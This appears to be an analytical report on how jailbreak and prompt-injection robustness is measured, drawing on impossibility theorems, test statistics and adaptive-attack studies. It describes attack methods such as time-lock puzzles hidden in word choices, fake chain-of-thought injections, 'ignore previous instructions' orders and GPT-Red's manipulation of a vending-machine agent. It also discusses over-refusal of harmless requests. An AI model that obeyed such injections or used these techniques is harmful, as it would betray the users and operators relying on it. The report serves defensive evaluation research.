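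*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to construct a model that no fast prompt filter can protect. An attacker encrypts a harmful request with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a long computation to open, then encodes the result in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle and obey the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle and can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

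The difference in speed is realistic, because companies want filters that cost much less to run than the model. The model is less realistic. Ball and colleagues designed it to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, and they admit that this may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses which once looked contrived have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016. Another of their theorems covers output filters, even ones that run for longer than the model, but it requires both the model and the definition of harm to be specially constructed. Both theorems concern filters whose only input is text, so they don't cover a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

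Some defences rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) give every prompt a risk score and count it as safe if the score is below a certain threshold. They assume that the defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, and that there is no gap between safe and unsafe prompts. A series of safe prompts can then approach a prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold. Since the defence changes none of the safe prompts, it can't change that one either, so at least one prompt that doesn't count as safe gets through.

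The proof is correct, and Bhatt's team checked it in Lean, a proof-checking language. But letting through a single borderline prompt is hardly a serious breach. The stronger conclusion, that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts gets through, holds only if the risk rises steeply enough near the threshold. The proof also does not cover training, output filters or classifiers that reject prompts, which make up most of the defenses AI companies use.

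Each of these theorems shows that, under stated conditions, one class of defence cannot be guaranteed to work. None of them gives the failure rate of a product in use, so developers have to estimate it from tests.

### What a test with no successes shows

Suppose testers make n independent random attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

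For example, 129 attempts without a success (a figure from a test covered in "Experiments: known attacks against attackers who adapt") would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 30 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

More testing lowers the bound but never brings it to zero. To get it down to one in a million, testers need about three million attempts without a success. If the developer then retrains the model, those results are for a model no longer in use, and the testers have to start again.

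### Estimating how many kinds remain unseen

The attacks testers have found give some information about the ones they haven't. Suppose testers collect 500 successful attacks and sort them by technique, and 60 of the techniques appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next successful attack uses a new technique is about 60/500, or 12%.

This is because 60 of the 500 attacks used a technique that none of the other 499 used. If the last attack to arrive had been any one of those 60, it would have looked new, and a random pick from the 500 has a 60 in 500 chance of being one of them. The estimate applies to the next successful attack, not the next attempt, and it doesn't measure how harmful a new technique would be.

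Ecologists use this method to estimate how many species they have yet to find. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought it to fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which a program called a fuzzer runs other software on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. He treated each path that an input can take through the software as a species.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day the chance had fallen to about 8 in ten million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, and the chance that the next input would cause one was no higher than the chance of a new path, since a crash would have counted as a new path. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the same bound for any testing campaign that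 has exposed no errors.

Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". Böhme answers that testing can show their absence with a certain probability, though he notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

A fuzzer can identify a path automatically, but somebody has to decide when two jailbreaks are of the same kind. If testers count every wording as a separate kind, all 500 attacks are one-offs and the estimate is 100%. If they use a few broad categories, such as role-play, the estimate may fall to zero. An estimate of 12% is therefore useful only if the testers explain clearly how they sorted the attacks. Ideally, they would group attacks that the same patch would stop.

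### Attackers do not sample at random

Both calculations assume that the next attack comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Suppose a testing program generates prompts at random, and one in a billion of them defeats the model. Three million attempts would almost certainly miss every such prompt, and the testers would correctly report a success rate below one in a million. An attacker who finds one of these prompts by studying the defence can use it every time. The testers' bound would still be true of random prompts, but it would not apply to this attacker.

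The defenders' own searches aren't random either. OpenAI's attacker model for Atlas, for example, bases each new draft on how the last one did. If 129 revisions of one idea fail, the developer has learned little about other ideas, so the 2.3% figure would be too optimistic.

Böhme had a milder form of this problem, because his fuzzer also uses earlier results to choose new inputs. Ten minutes into the run, he predicted that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7% of the library's code five minutes later, but it had covered 83.3%. Most of his other predictions were within one percentage point, and his estimates generally improved as the fuzzer ran longer. But the fuzzer wasn't designed to make his predictions fail, whereas an attacker has good reason to look where the testers haven't.

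The estimates are still useful for attackers who choose their attacks the way the testers do. Many people who want a jailbreak probably copy one from a public forum. If testers sample from the same forums, their results should predict fairly well how often these people succeed, at least until someone posts a new method.

### Forecasting rare failures

Even when attackers don't adapt, a small test can miss prompts that will turn up once millions of people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a way to predict how effective the worst of those prompts will be.

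Jones and colleagues give each test prompt a probability of working instead of a pass or fail. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still work once in ten thousand tries. The highest probability in a set of prompts, p, tends to rise as the set grows. They found that this rise is usually regular, with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinking −log p by roughly the same factor.

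Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best of 100 prompts works once in 10⁶ tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the best of 10,000 prompts will work about once in 460 tries, and the best of 100,000 about once in 60. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it.

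They tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a model to write 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to predict the most effective of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But across all the test sizes, the average error was about a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind, because a developer who relies on one may release a model that needs more work.

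Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which any answer containing a key word counted as a success. In that test, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most effective prompt would work in more than half of attempts.

They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is effective, because small chances add up over many different prompts. A developer who looked only for prompts that work reliably would miss this risk.

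The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt their requests to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues checked it on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Popular models receive billions of queries a day, so a forecast from a thousand prompts would have to extrapolate to about a million times as many queries, and it would be expensive to check whether the trend continues that far.

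Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with live traffic. This would help when users' requests change gradually, but much less with a jailbreak that someone has perfected on another model, because the traffic may contain nothing like it until the attack begins.

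## Experiments: known attacks against attackers who adapt

A robustness test sends attacks to a model and counts how many succeed. The tester chooses a target, an attacker, a budget and a judge, and each choice can change the result severalfold. For example, GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on indirect injection was eighteenfold in OpenAI's internal test but only about threefold in Gray Swan's, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

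### How each choice moves the score

An attack's success rate against the same model can vary with the setting in which the model works. VentureBeat reported two results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

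Resistance also depends on the attack's route. According to OpenAI figures reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. That is one failure in 10,000 for direct injection and about one in 35 for indirect injection, which is the figure that someone who runs an email agent needs.

Testers mainly choose between static and adaptive attackers. Static tests are easy to repeat, but developers patch attacks that circulate publicly, so a model may pass only because it resists those exact texts. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expected published jailbreaks to work poorly for this reason, so they mostly rebuilt the underlying techniques in new wording.

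In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested 21 scenarios in which an attacking model could read the defender's earlier answers and change its approach between rounds. The attacker succeeded only 0–1% of the time in the first round, so a one-round test would have found almost nothing to repair.

The attacker's budget covers attempts, computing power and information. An attacker with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to help, while an ordinary customer sees only the answers. Some systems also return confidence scores, which an attacker can use to judge whether a failed attempt came close.

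Finally, an attack's measured success rate depends on how the answers are judged. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated jailbreaks against three Claude models and asked five models from different companies to judge every apparent success. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% harmful. Against Claude Opus 4.8, the two main kinds of attack succeeded 10.39% of the time if one vote is enough and 1.37% if all five judges must agree. Judges also have to read whole answers, because about a fifth of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that Franco read opened with a refusal or a warning, and most of those then supplied the content anyway.

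### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. Those evaluations typically used a fixed set of old attacks, or a generic attack program that took no account of the particular defence.

In each of the study's automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes attack texts, scores how well each one did, and revises the promising ones. In one version, the attacking model also trains on the scores. Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also ran an online contest with over 500 participants.

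| Defence | How it should work | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Over 95% succeeded (as low as 1% under static attacks) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% (as low as 1% under static attacks) |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, optimised against known attacks | 98% |
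| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% (2% under static attacks) |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the untrusted text stops a model from repeating a secret word | The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
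| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The table doesn't rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept the test that each defence's designers had used, and some tests are harder than others. But the two MELON figures are comparable, and they suggest that keeping the method secret gave little protection, because an attacker who knew nothing about it succeeded about three times in four.

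The three training-based defences relied on attacks prepared in advance, so they had much the same weakness as a static test. Nasr and colleagues point out that training has worked better for image classifiers when a program keeps developing new attacks against the model as it learns, though only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's training of Atlas against its own attacker model is closer to this approach.

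Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers favourable conditions. The attacker received each classifier's verdict and confidence score, which a company could keep from outsiders. The researchers also assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence at all. An operator therefore can't tell from a success rate above 90% whether a successful attack costs ten dollars or ten thousand.

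The contestants had less feedback but still produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 123 that got past classifiers in their strictest setting. Together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This gives some support to Anthropic's view that people find better attacks than automated systems, but the comparison was between hundreds of people and one search program.

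The study appeared in October 2025, and its targets included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B. It doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.5 or later Claude models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's exchange classifier. Most of the defences are research designs that the team tested one at a time, so the 90% figure doesn't show how often current products fail. The study is still good evidence against relying on static tests, because a defence that scored 2% on one of them offered almost no protection.

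### One attempt and two hundred

The Opus 4.6 card gives results for repeated attacks as well. On the graphical interface, without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% within 200. This is a large increase, but it is far smaller than independent attempts would produce. With a 17.8% chance each time, the probability that all 200 attempts fail is

(1 − 0.178)^200,

or about one in 10^17. Eight independent attempts would already have reached 79%.

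The formula goes wrong because the test averages over scenarios that differ in difficulty. If a single attempt on scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ, then

success at k = the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all scenarios.

This is never higher than what the simple formula gives for the average p, and it is lower whenever the scenarios differ. For example, if a test has two scenarios, one where every attempt fails and one where 35.6% of attempts succeed, the average success rate for a single attempt is 17.8%. After 200 attempts on each, at least one has almost certainly succeeded in the second scenario and none has in the first, so the success rate at 200 is 50%.

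Opus 4.6's weaknesses were unevenly spread across the scenarios. About 21% of the scenarios resisted all 200 attempts. By the rule of three, attempts on such a scenario probably succeed less than 1.5% of the time, which is under a tenth of the average success rate across all scenarios. The other scenarios must have an average success rate of at least 22% per attempt. If the attacker was learning from its failures, its later attempts should have been better than its early ones, which makes the resistance of that 21% more impressive.

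These two figures don't show how the weak scenarios differ. Most may break within ten attempts, or some may break right away while others take a hundred. The success rate after ten attempts would help to distinguish these cases. The difference affects repairs because developers can look for a common cause among scenarios that break right away and can retest a patch quickly, but retesting is slow when a weakness takes a hundred attempts to find.

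The safeguards doubled the share of scenarios that resisted attack, from 21% to 43%, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in 57.1% of them.

### Why one model can have several injection rates

A published attack success rate is hard to use without knowing what it counts. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's card for Fable 5, gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive injections against the model as a coding agent, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts, the agent is very hard to attack. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time.

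Gray Swan's benchmark allows comparisons between companies because its attacks come from a red-teaming contest, outside all of them. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Claude Opus 5 has published scores of both 2.0% and 4.8%. Both can be correct if the tests differed in the number of attempts, the version of the benchmark, or settings such as whether the model reasons at length before acting. A small difference in attempts would be enough, since at 2.0% per attempt, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 5.9% of the time. Astra's score of 8.5% allows the attacker 15 attempts, so neither Opus 5 figure shows that Opus 5 is safer than Astra.

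Anthropic also tested Opus 5 for injection in its own evaluations. With safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. As calculated earlier, a success rate of up to 2.3% is still possible given this result. The result also doesn't prove an improvement on Opus 4.5, whose browser agent had a rate of 1.4% with safeguards. If the rate were still 1.4% and the scenarios were independent and equally hard, there would be about a one in six chance of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios. Several attempts per scenario would strengthen the result for those 129 scenarios, but wouldn't add any new ones.

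### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from insults and medical advice to malware. Uncensored open-weight models wrote the attacks, and an attack counted as a jailbreak if at least four of the five judges rated the answer harmful.

The study compared several kinds of attack. Tree search adapts by trying several prompts and developing the most promising ones based on the target's answers. Persuasion rewrites the request once to make it sound reasonable, without using any answers from the target. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, are the same for every target. Franco also tried a method that rewrites one prompt after each refusal, but it covered only part of the list and was not tested on Fable 5.1.

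| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Share of tree-search and persuasion attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts that got an answer | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got an answer | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

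Franco made about 47,000 attempts with fixed disguises against each of two models, and almost none worked. A developer who tested only these disguises would have concluded that both models were nearly immune. On Fable 5.1, persuasion did almost as well as tree search even though it uses no feedback, which complicates Franco's conclusion that adaptive attacks won decisively. A newly written attack may be dangerous even if the attacker never adapts it.

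Fable 5 scored well under tree search in large part because it often gave no answer. When it did answer, it was about as easy to jailbreak as Opus 4.8. Giving no answer to a harmful request is a success for safety, but a developer who later makes the model less evasive, perhaps because customers complain, could lose much of that protection. Fable 5's resistance to persuasion is more solid, since it remains when only answered attempts are counted.

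Overall rates also don't show where each model is weak. On the two attacks that all three faced, Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, while Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A company that deploys a model needs the figures for the harms its own product could cause.

It is less certain that Fable 5.1 is weaker than its predecessor, Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, and a better attacker would raise the success rate even if the two targets were equally strong. Franco replies that a better attacker should affect all attacks about equally, whereas the gap on tree search is zero when only answered attempts are counted. But the study reports rates of 12.07% and 9.74%, so a gap remains. The persuasion result is harder to explain this way, since the rate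 among answered attempts rose almost fourteenfold and the two attacking models are of similar size. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question. The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 also depends on how many judges' votes are required, because Opus 4.8 does worse if one or two are enough.

Anthropic announced the next version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 performed so differently that their results are a poor guide to Fable 5.2, which needs its own tests.

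### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, measures robustness by how much an attacker would have to spend. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. These combine into more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced red-teamer design another 500.

Each attack then went through up to three rounds in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The first round used eight forbidden requests from the domain. Attacks that worked on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of these moved on to the full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as universal. Anthropic's 2025 trial required answers to all ten of its questions, so jailbreak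 counts from the two tests aren't comparable.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For Grok, 63 successes in 1,000 tries means about one universal jailbreak every 16 tries, at less than $4 a try. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a lower price per jailbreak, $24, for the cyber domain alone. These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

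The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, based on the same kind of reasoning as the rule of three. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but if one exists among these combinations, someone searching at random would probably have to spend at least $14,000 to find it.

The automated judge probably missed some jailbreaks. Members of FAR.AI's red team checked 600 answers and found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the misses were evenly spread, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. But the judge may mostly miss vaguer answers, which would make the effect on strong jailbreaks smaller. Timm and colleagues think the errors don't change how the models compare, and they are probably right because the gaps between the models are so large.

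The expert's attacks were universal far more often than the random ones. But both searches did well and badly in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across Grok and Gemini. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and didn't find new ones. This isn't surprising, since both searches drew on the same 67 techniques and couldn't have found a jailbreak that depends on any other technique.

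FAR.AI also left out every method that revises an attack in response to the target, because running such methods for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can work particularly well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The test is therefore least informative about the two models with the best scores. Franco's tree search got harmful answers from Fable 5, although many of the requests were milder than FAR.AI's and each success covered only one request. The $14,000 limit doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts, or to one with a technique that FAR.AI didn't include.

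## Experiments: whether a patch also stops attacks not yet seen

Suppose a developer learns that a model answers forbidden requests when users write them in a simple cipher. A patch should at least stop the prompts that users reported. It may also stop variants, such as the same request in another cipher. A very good patch would also stop other kinds of attacks, such as role-play.

To learn much about whether a patch will stop unknown attacks, a developer has to test it on different kinds of attack from those it was built to stop. Developers can generate thousands of variants of a known attack and train on them, but they can't do this for a kind of attack nobody has found. Researchers imitate this situation by holding some attacks out of training, and the test gives stronger evidence the more those attacks differ from the ones used in training.

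### Patches made from a few examples

In an early experiment, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer could patch jailbreaks after seeing very few of them. The team started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to imitate the example with other harmful requests. The team retrained a classifier on these imitations, mixed with harmless messages from real users, and had it screen the prompts sent to three models, including GPT-4o.

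New attacks that used the same strategies then succeeded over 240 times less often than before, and unfamiliar variants succeeded over 15 times less often. In the cipher strategy, for example, the familiar attacks used a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, while the variant used Morse code. The imitations accounted for much of the reduction. When the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

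Peng's team also had a model write text patterns to block, much like Google's "point fixes". These patterns worked well against familiar attacks but lost far more of their effect on the variants.

The training data included an example of every strategy in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new one. Training on five strategies and testing on the sixth would have better tested its response to unknown attacks. This kind of patch also comes only after somebody has noticed an attack, and Peng and colleagues warn that it may not be enough where a single answer can do great harm.

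*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a test that comes closer. The defence adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words influence the next one. One version, trained only on plain harmful requests, rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Another, also trained on jailbreaks written by people and found by an optimisation program, rejected 96.58%. Training on jailbreaks therefore made almost no difference, probably because the defence learned to recognise harmful requests and could ignore the disguise around them. But both kinds of jailbreak were well known, and a new kind might hide the request better.

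### Google's test with an unfamiliar tool

Prompt injections don't share a forbidden request in this way. An instruction to send an email is harmless from the user but an attack from a stranger's web page. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that a model that never produces offensive or dangerous text could still obey an injection, because the instruction looks legitimate. A patch therefore has to teach the model to consider where an instruction came from.

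Google DeepMind tried to do this for Gemini 2.5. Its researchers generated many conversations in which a model used tools, and automated attackers wrote injections that succeeded in them. To get examples of correct behaviour, the researchers added a warning to the prompt and kept the answers in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user asked. They then trained Gemini on these answers.

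They included attacks through email in the training but none through calendar events, to see whether the training would carry over to calendar attacks. They then ran three automated attack methods against the new model. Tree search and actor-critic both write attacks in ordinary language and revise them, while beam search builds strings of random-looking tokens. The goal of each attack was to make the model leak a user's passport number.

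| Attack method | Email (in training): Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar (not in training): Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Training lowered the attack success rate by an average of about 47 percentage points for both email and the calendar. These averages overstate how well the protection carried over to the calendar, because an attacker can choose the most effective method, tree search. Against tree search, training lowered the success rate by 46 points for email but only 5 for the calendar, so an attacker who knew about the calendar tool could still succeed almost as often as before. Shi's team thinks part of the reason is that Gemini 2.5 is more capable than its predecessor. Models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

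The team had first tried a static test, which gave a much better result. It replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were not in the training data. The attacks' success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

Even the calendar test changed only the tool and used the same three attack methods that had produced the training data. Shi's team therefore calls the protection against other attacks "unquantifiable" and recommends adding defences outside the model. When the researchers followed the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information, the success rate of tree search on the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning accounts for most of the drop, since only 10.8% of attacks succeeded against the older Gemini 2.0 with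 the same warning. However, the researchers suspect that the warning suits their simple test and would do worse against attacks that take several steps.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI searches for new kinds of attack itself, so that fewer remain unknown when it releases a model. It had trained an attacker model for the Atlas browser, and in July 2026 it announced a stronger one called GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI built the model from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models.

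GPT-Red learned to attack through self-play with several defending models, which were trained at the same time. In each round, a defender has an ordinary task, such as researching a question on the web. GPT-Red gets a goal, such as leaking the user's data, and permission to change one thing the defender will read, such as a search result. It tries drafts on the defender and sometimes sees the defender's full reasoning and actions. When it submits a final version, automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. Training rewards GPT-Red if the attack works and the defender if it resists and finishes its task, then updates both models.

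Once the defenders learn to resist one approach, the attacker has to find another. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against several models with different weaknesses produced more varied attacks. The first attacks were blunt orders to ignore previous instructions, and more elaborate ones appeared later.

OpenAI compared its attacker model, GPT-Red, with people by rebuilding the scenarios of a public prompt injection contest. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), the model found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for the human contestants. The model had not trained on any of these scenarios or goals. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item costing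 over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

These results show that GPT-Red searches well once somebody has chosen the scenario, the goal and the place for the attack. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The contest comparison did not test this ability to find new scenarios and classes, which matters most for unknown attacks.

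There is some evidence that GPT-Red finds the same attacks as outsiders. One of its discoveries was a class of attack called fake chain-of-thought, in which the injected text imitates the model's private reasoning, so the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. OpenAI's researchers believed this class was new, but another research group discovered it independently at about the same time. If such overlaps are common, internal searches will often give developers a chance to patch an attack before anyone uses it, but we can't tell how common they are from one example.

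### What GPT-5.6 learned from it

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red. Fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports that they succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections work on Sol. These are large improvements, but in both cases the test attacks resemble attacks the model trained on, so the results show only that the patch stops variants of those attacks.

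Other tests held out more.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Share of attacks it resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | The environments | 99.95% |
| GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | The scenarios and goals | Over 96% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, unseen datasets and agentic coding | Stronger attacks, new tasks or a whole field of work | Between just over 50% and 89% |
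| Old attacks by human contestants | The attacks and the people who wrote them | 100% |

To test GPT-5.6 on the strongest attacks, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset from each main field, such as web search, and all agentic coding out of the training. Scores on these tests were much lower than on the direct injections. Grading errors keep any model from reaching 100%, but they would have to be very common to explain a score near 50%. The training clearly helped on tasks the model hadn't seen, but the protection was far from complete.

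GPT-Red wrote the attacks in every row except the last, so most of the table tests GPT-5.6 in new situations, not against new attackers. The perfect score against human attacks is less impressive than it looks because those attacks were fixed in advance and people had beaten the older GPT-5.1 in only 13% of scenarios.

The results for jailbreaks suggest that training against injections may not generalize far. GPT-Red was trained relatively little on jailbreaks or on attacks spread over several messages. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as its recent predecessors against multi-turn jailbreaks. This version differed from the one tested in July and ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and OpenAI regarded the scores as a rough indication. Still, if training on injections had made the model more resistant to manipulation in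 general, its scores should have improved somewhat.

### Astra and its held-out attackers

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested new attackers as well as new situations. An attacker held out of training wrote half of the static jailbreak prompts, including half of those in the high-risk biology category, where refusals rose from 5.8% to 97.3%. Even if every failure in that category was on the held-out attacker's prompts, Astra refused 94.6% of them, so the new training must have worked against that attacker too.

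A second test used adaptive attackers that worked over several messages, and a model passed only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI calls this promising evidence of generalisation because the attackers were "held out and quite different" from those used in training. This result is the best published evidence that a patch to a current model also works against other kinds of attack.

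OpenAI doesn't explain how it judged the difference. An attacker whose output wasn't in the training data can still use the same tricks as the attackers whose output was. The multi-turn attackers came from OpenAI's own red teaming, and the static prompts came from models told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. People at the same company, working with similar models, may well think of similar attacks. OpenAI could check by sorting each attacker's successes by technique and reporting how many of the held-out attacker's techniques also appeared in training. If nearly all of them did, the high scores would mainly show resistance to variants of attacks seen in training. A separate score for the techniques that didn't appear would be more useful than the overall figure.

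Astra's rise from 96.23% to 99.79% on indirect injection is weaker evidence, because that test used GPT-Red's automated attacks and OpenAI had trained Astra with the same GPT-Red approach. Astra improved much less against Gray Swan's outside attacks, possibly because part of the gain applied only to attacks like GPT-Red's, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

### Refusals, lost abilities and old weaknesses

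A model that refuses more requests will resist more attacks, so a high score means less if the model also refuses legitimate requests. When trained on plain harmful requests, AttentionSwitch let through 98.52% of harmless requests, but its over-refusal rate was 10.32%. Tests of over-refusal typically use harmless questions that look dangerous, so the unnecessary refusals probably affect mostly people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. Peng's classifier caused only a small increase in refusals, but the test somewhat favored it because the harmless messages came from the same collection as those used in training.

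Retraining seems to have done the large commercial models little harm. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of ability in Gemini 2.5, which matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. They present this as a counterexample to the common belief that adversarial training always makes a model worse. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and didn't refuse more legitimate requests, though the company designed the refusal tests itself. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and also refused fewer harmless ones.

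Defences around the model can be more disruptive. Google's warning not to reveal private information would hinder a user who wants an assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent. Astra's monitors can interrupt long agent tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT the user may be able to review the action and continue, but OpenAI says a task run through its API stops.

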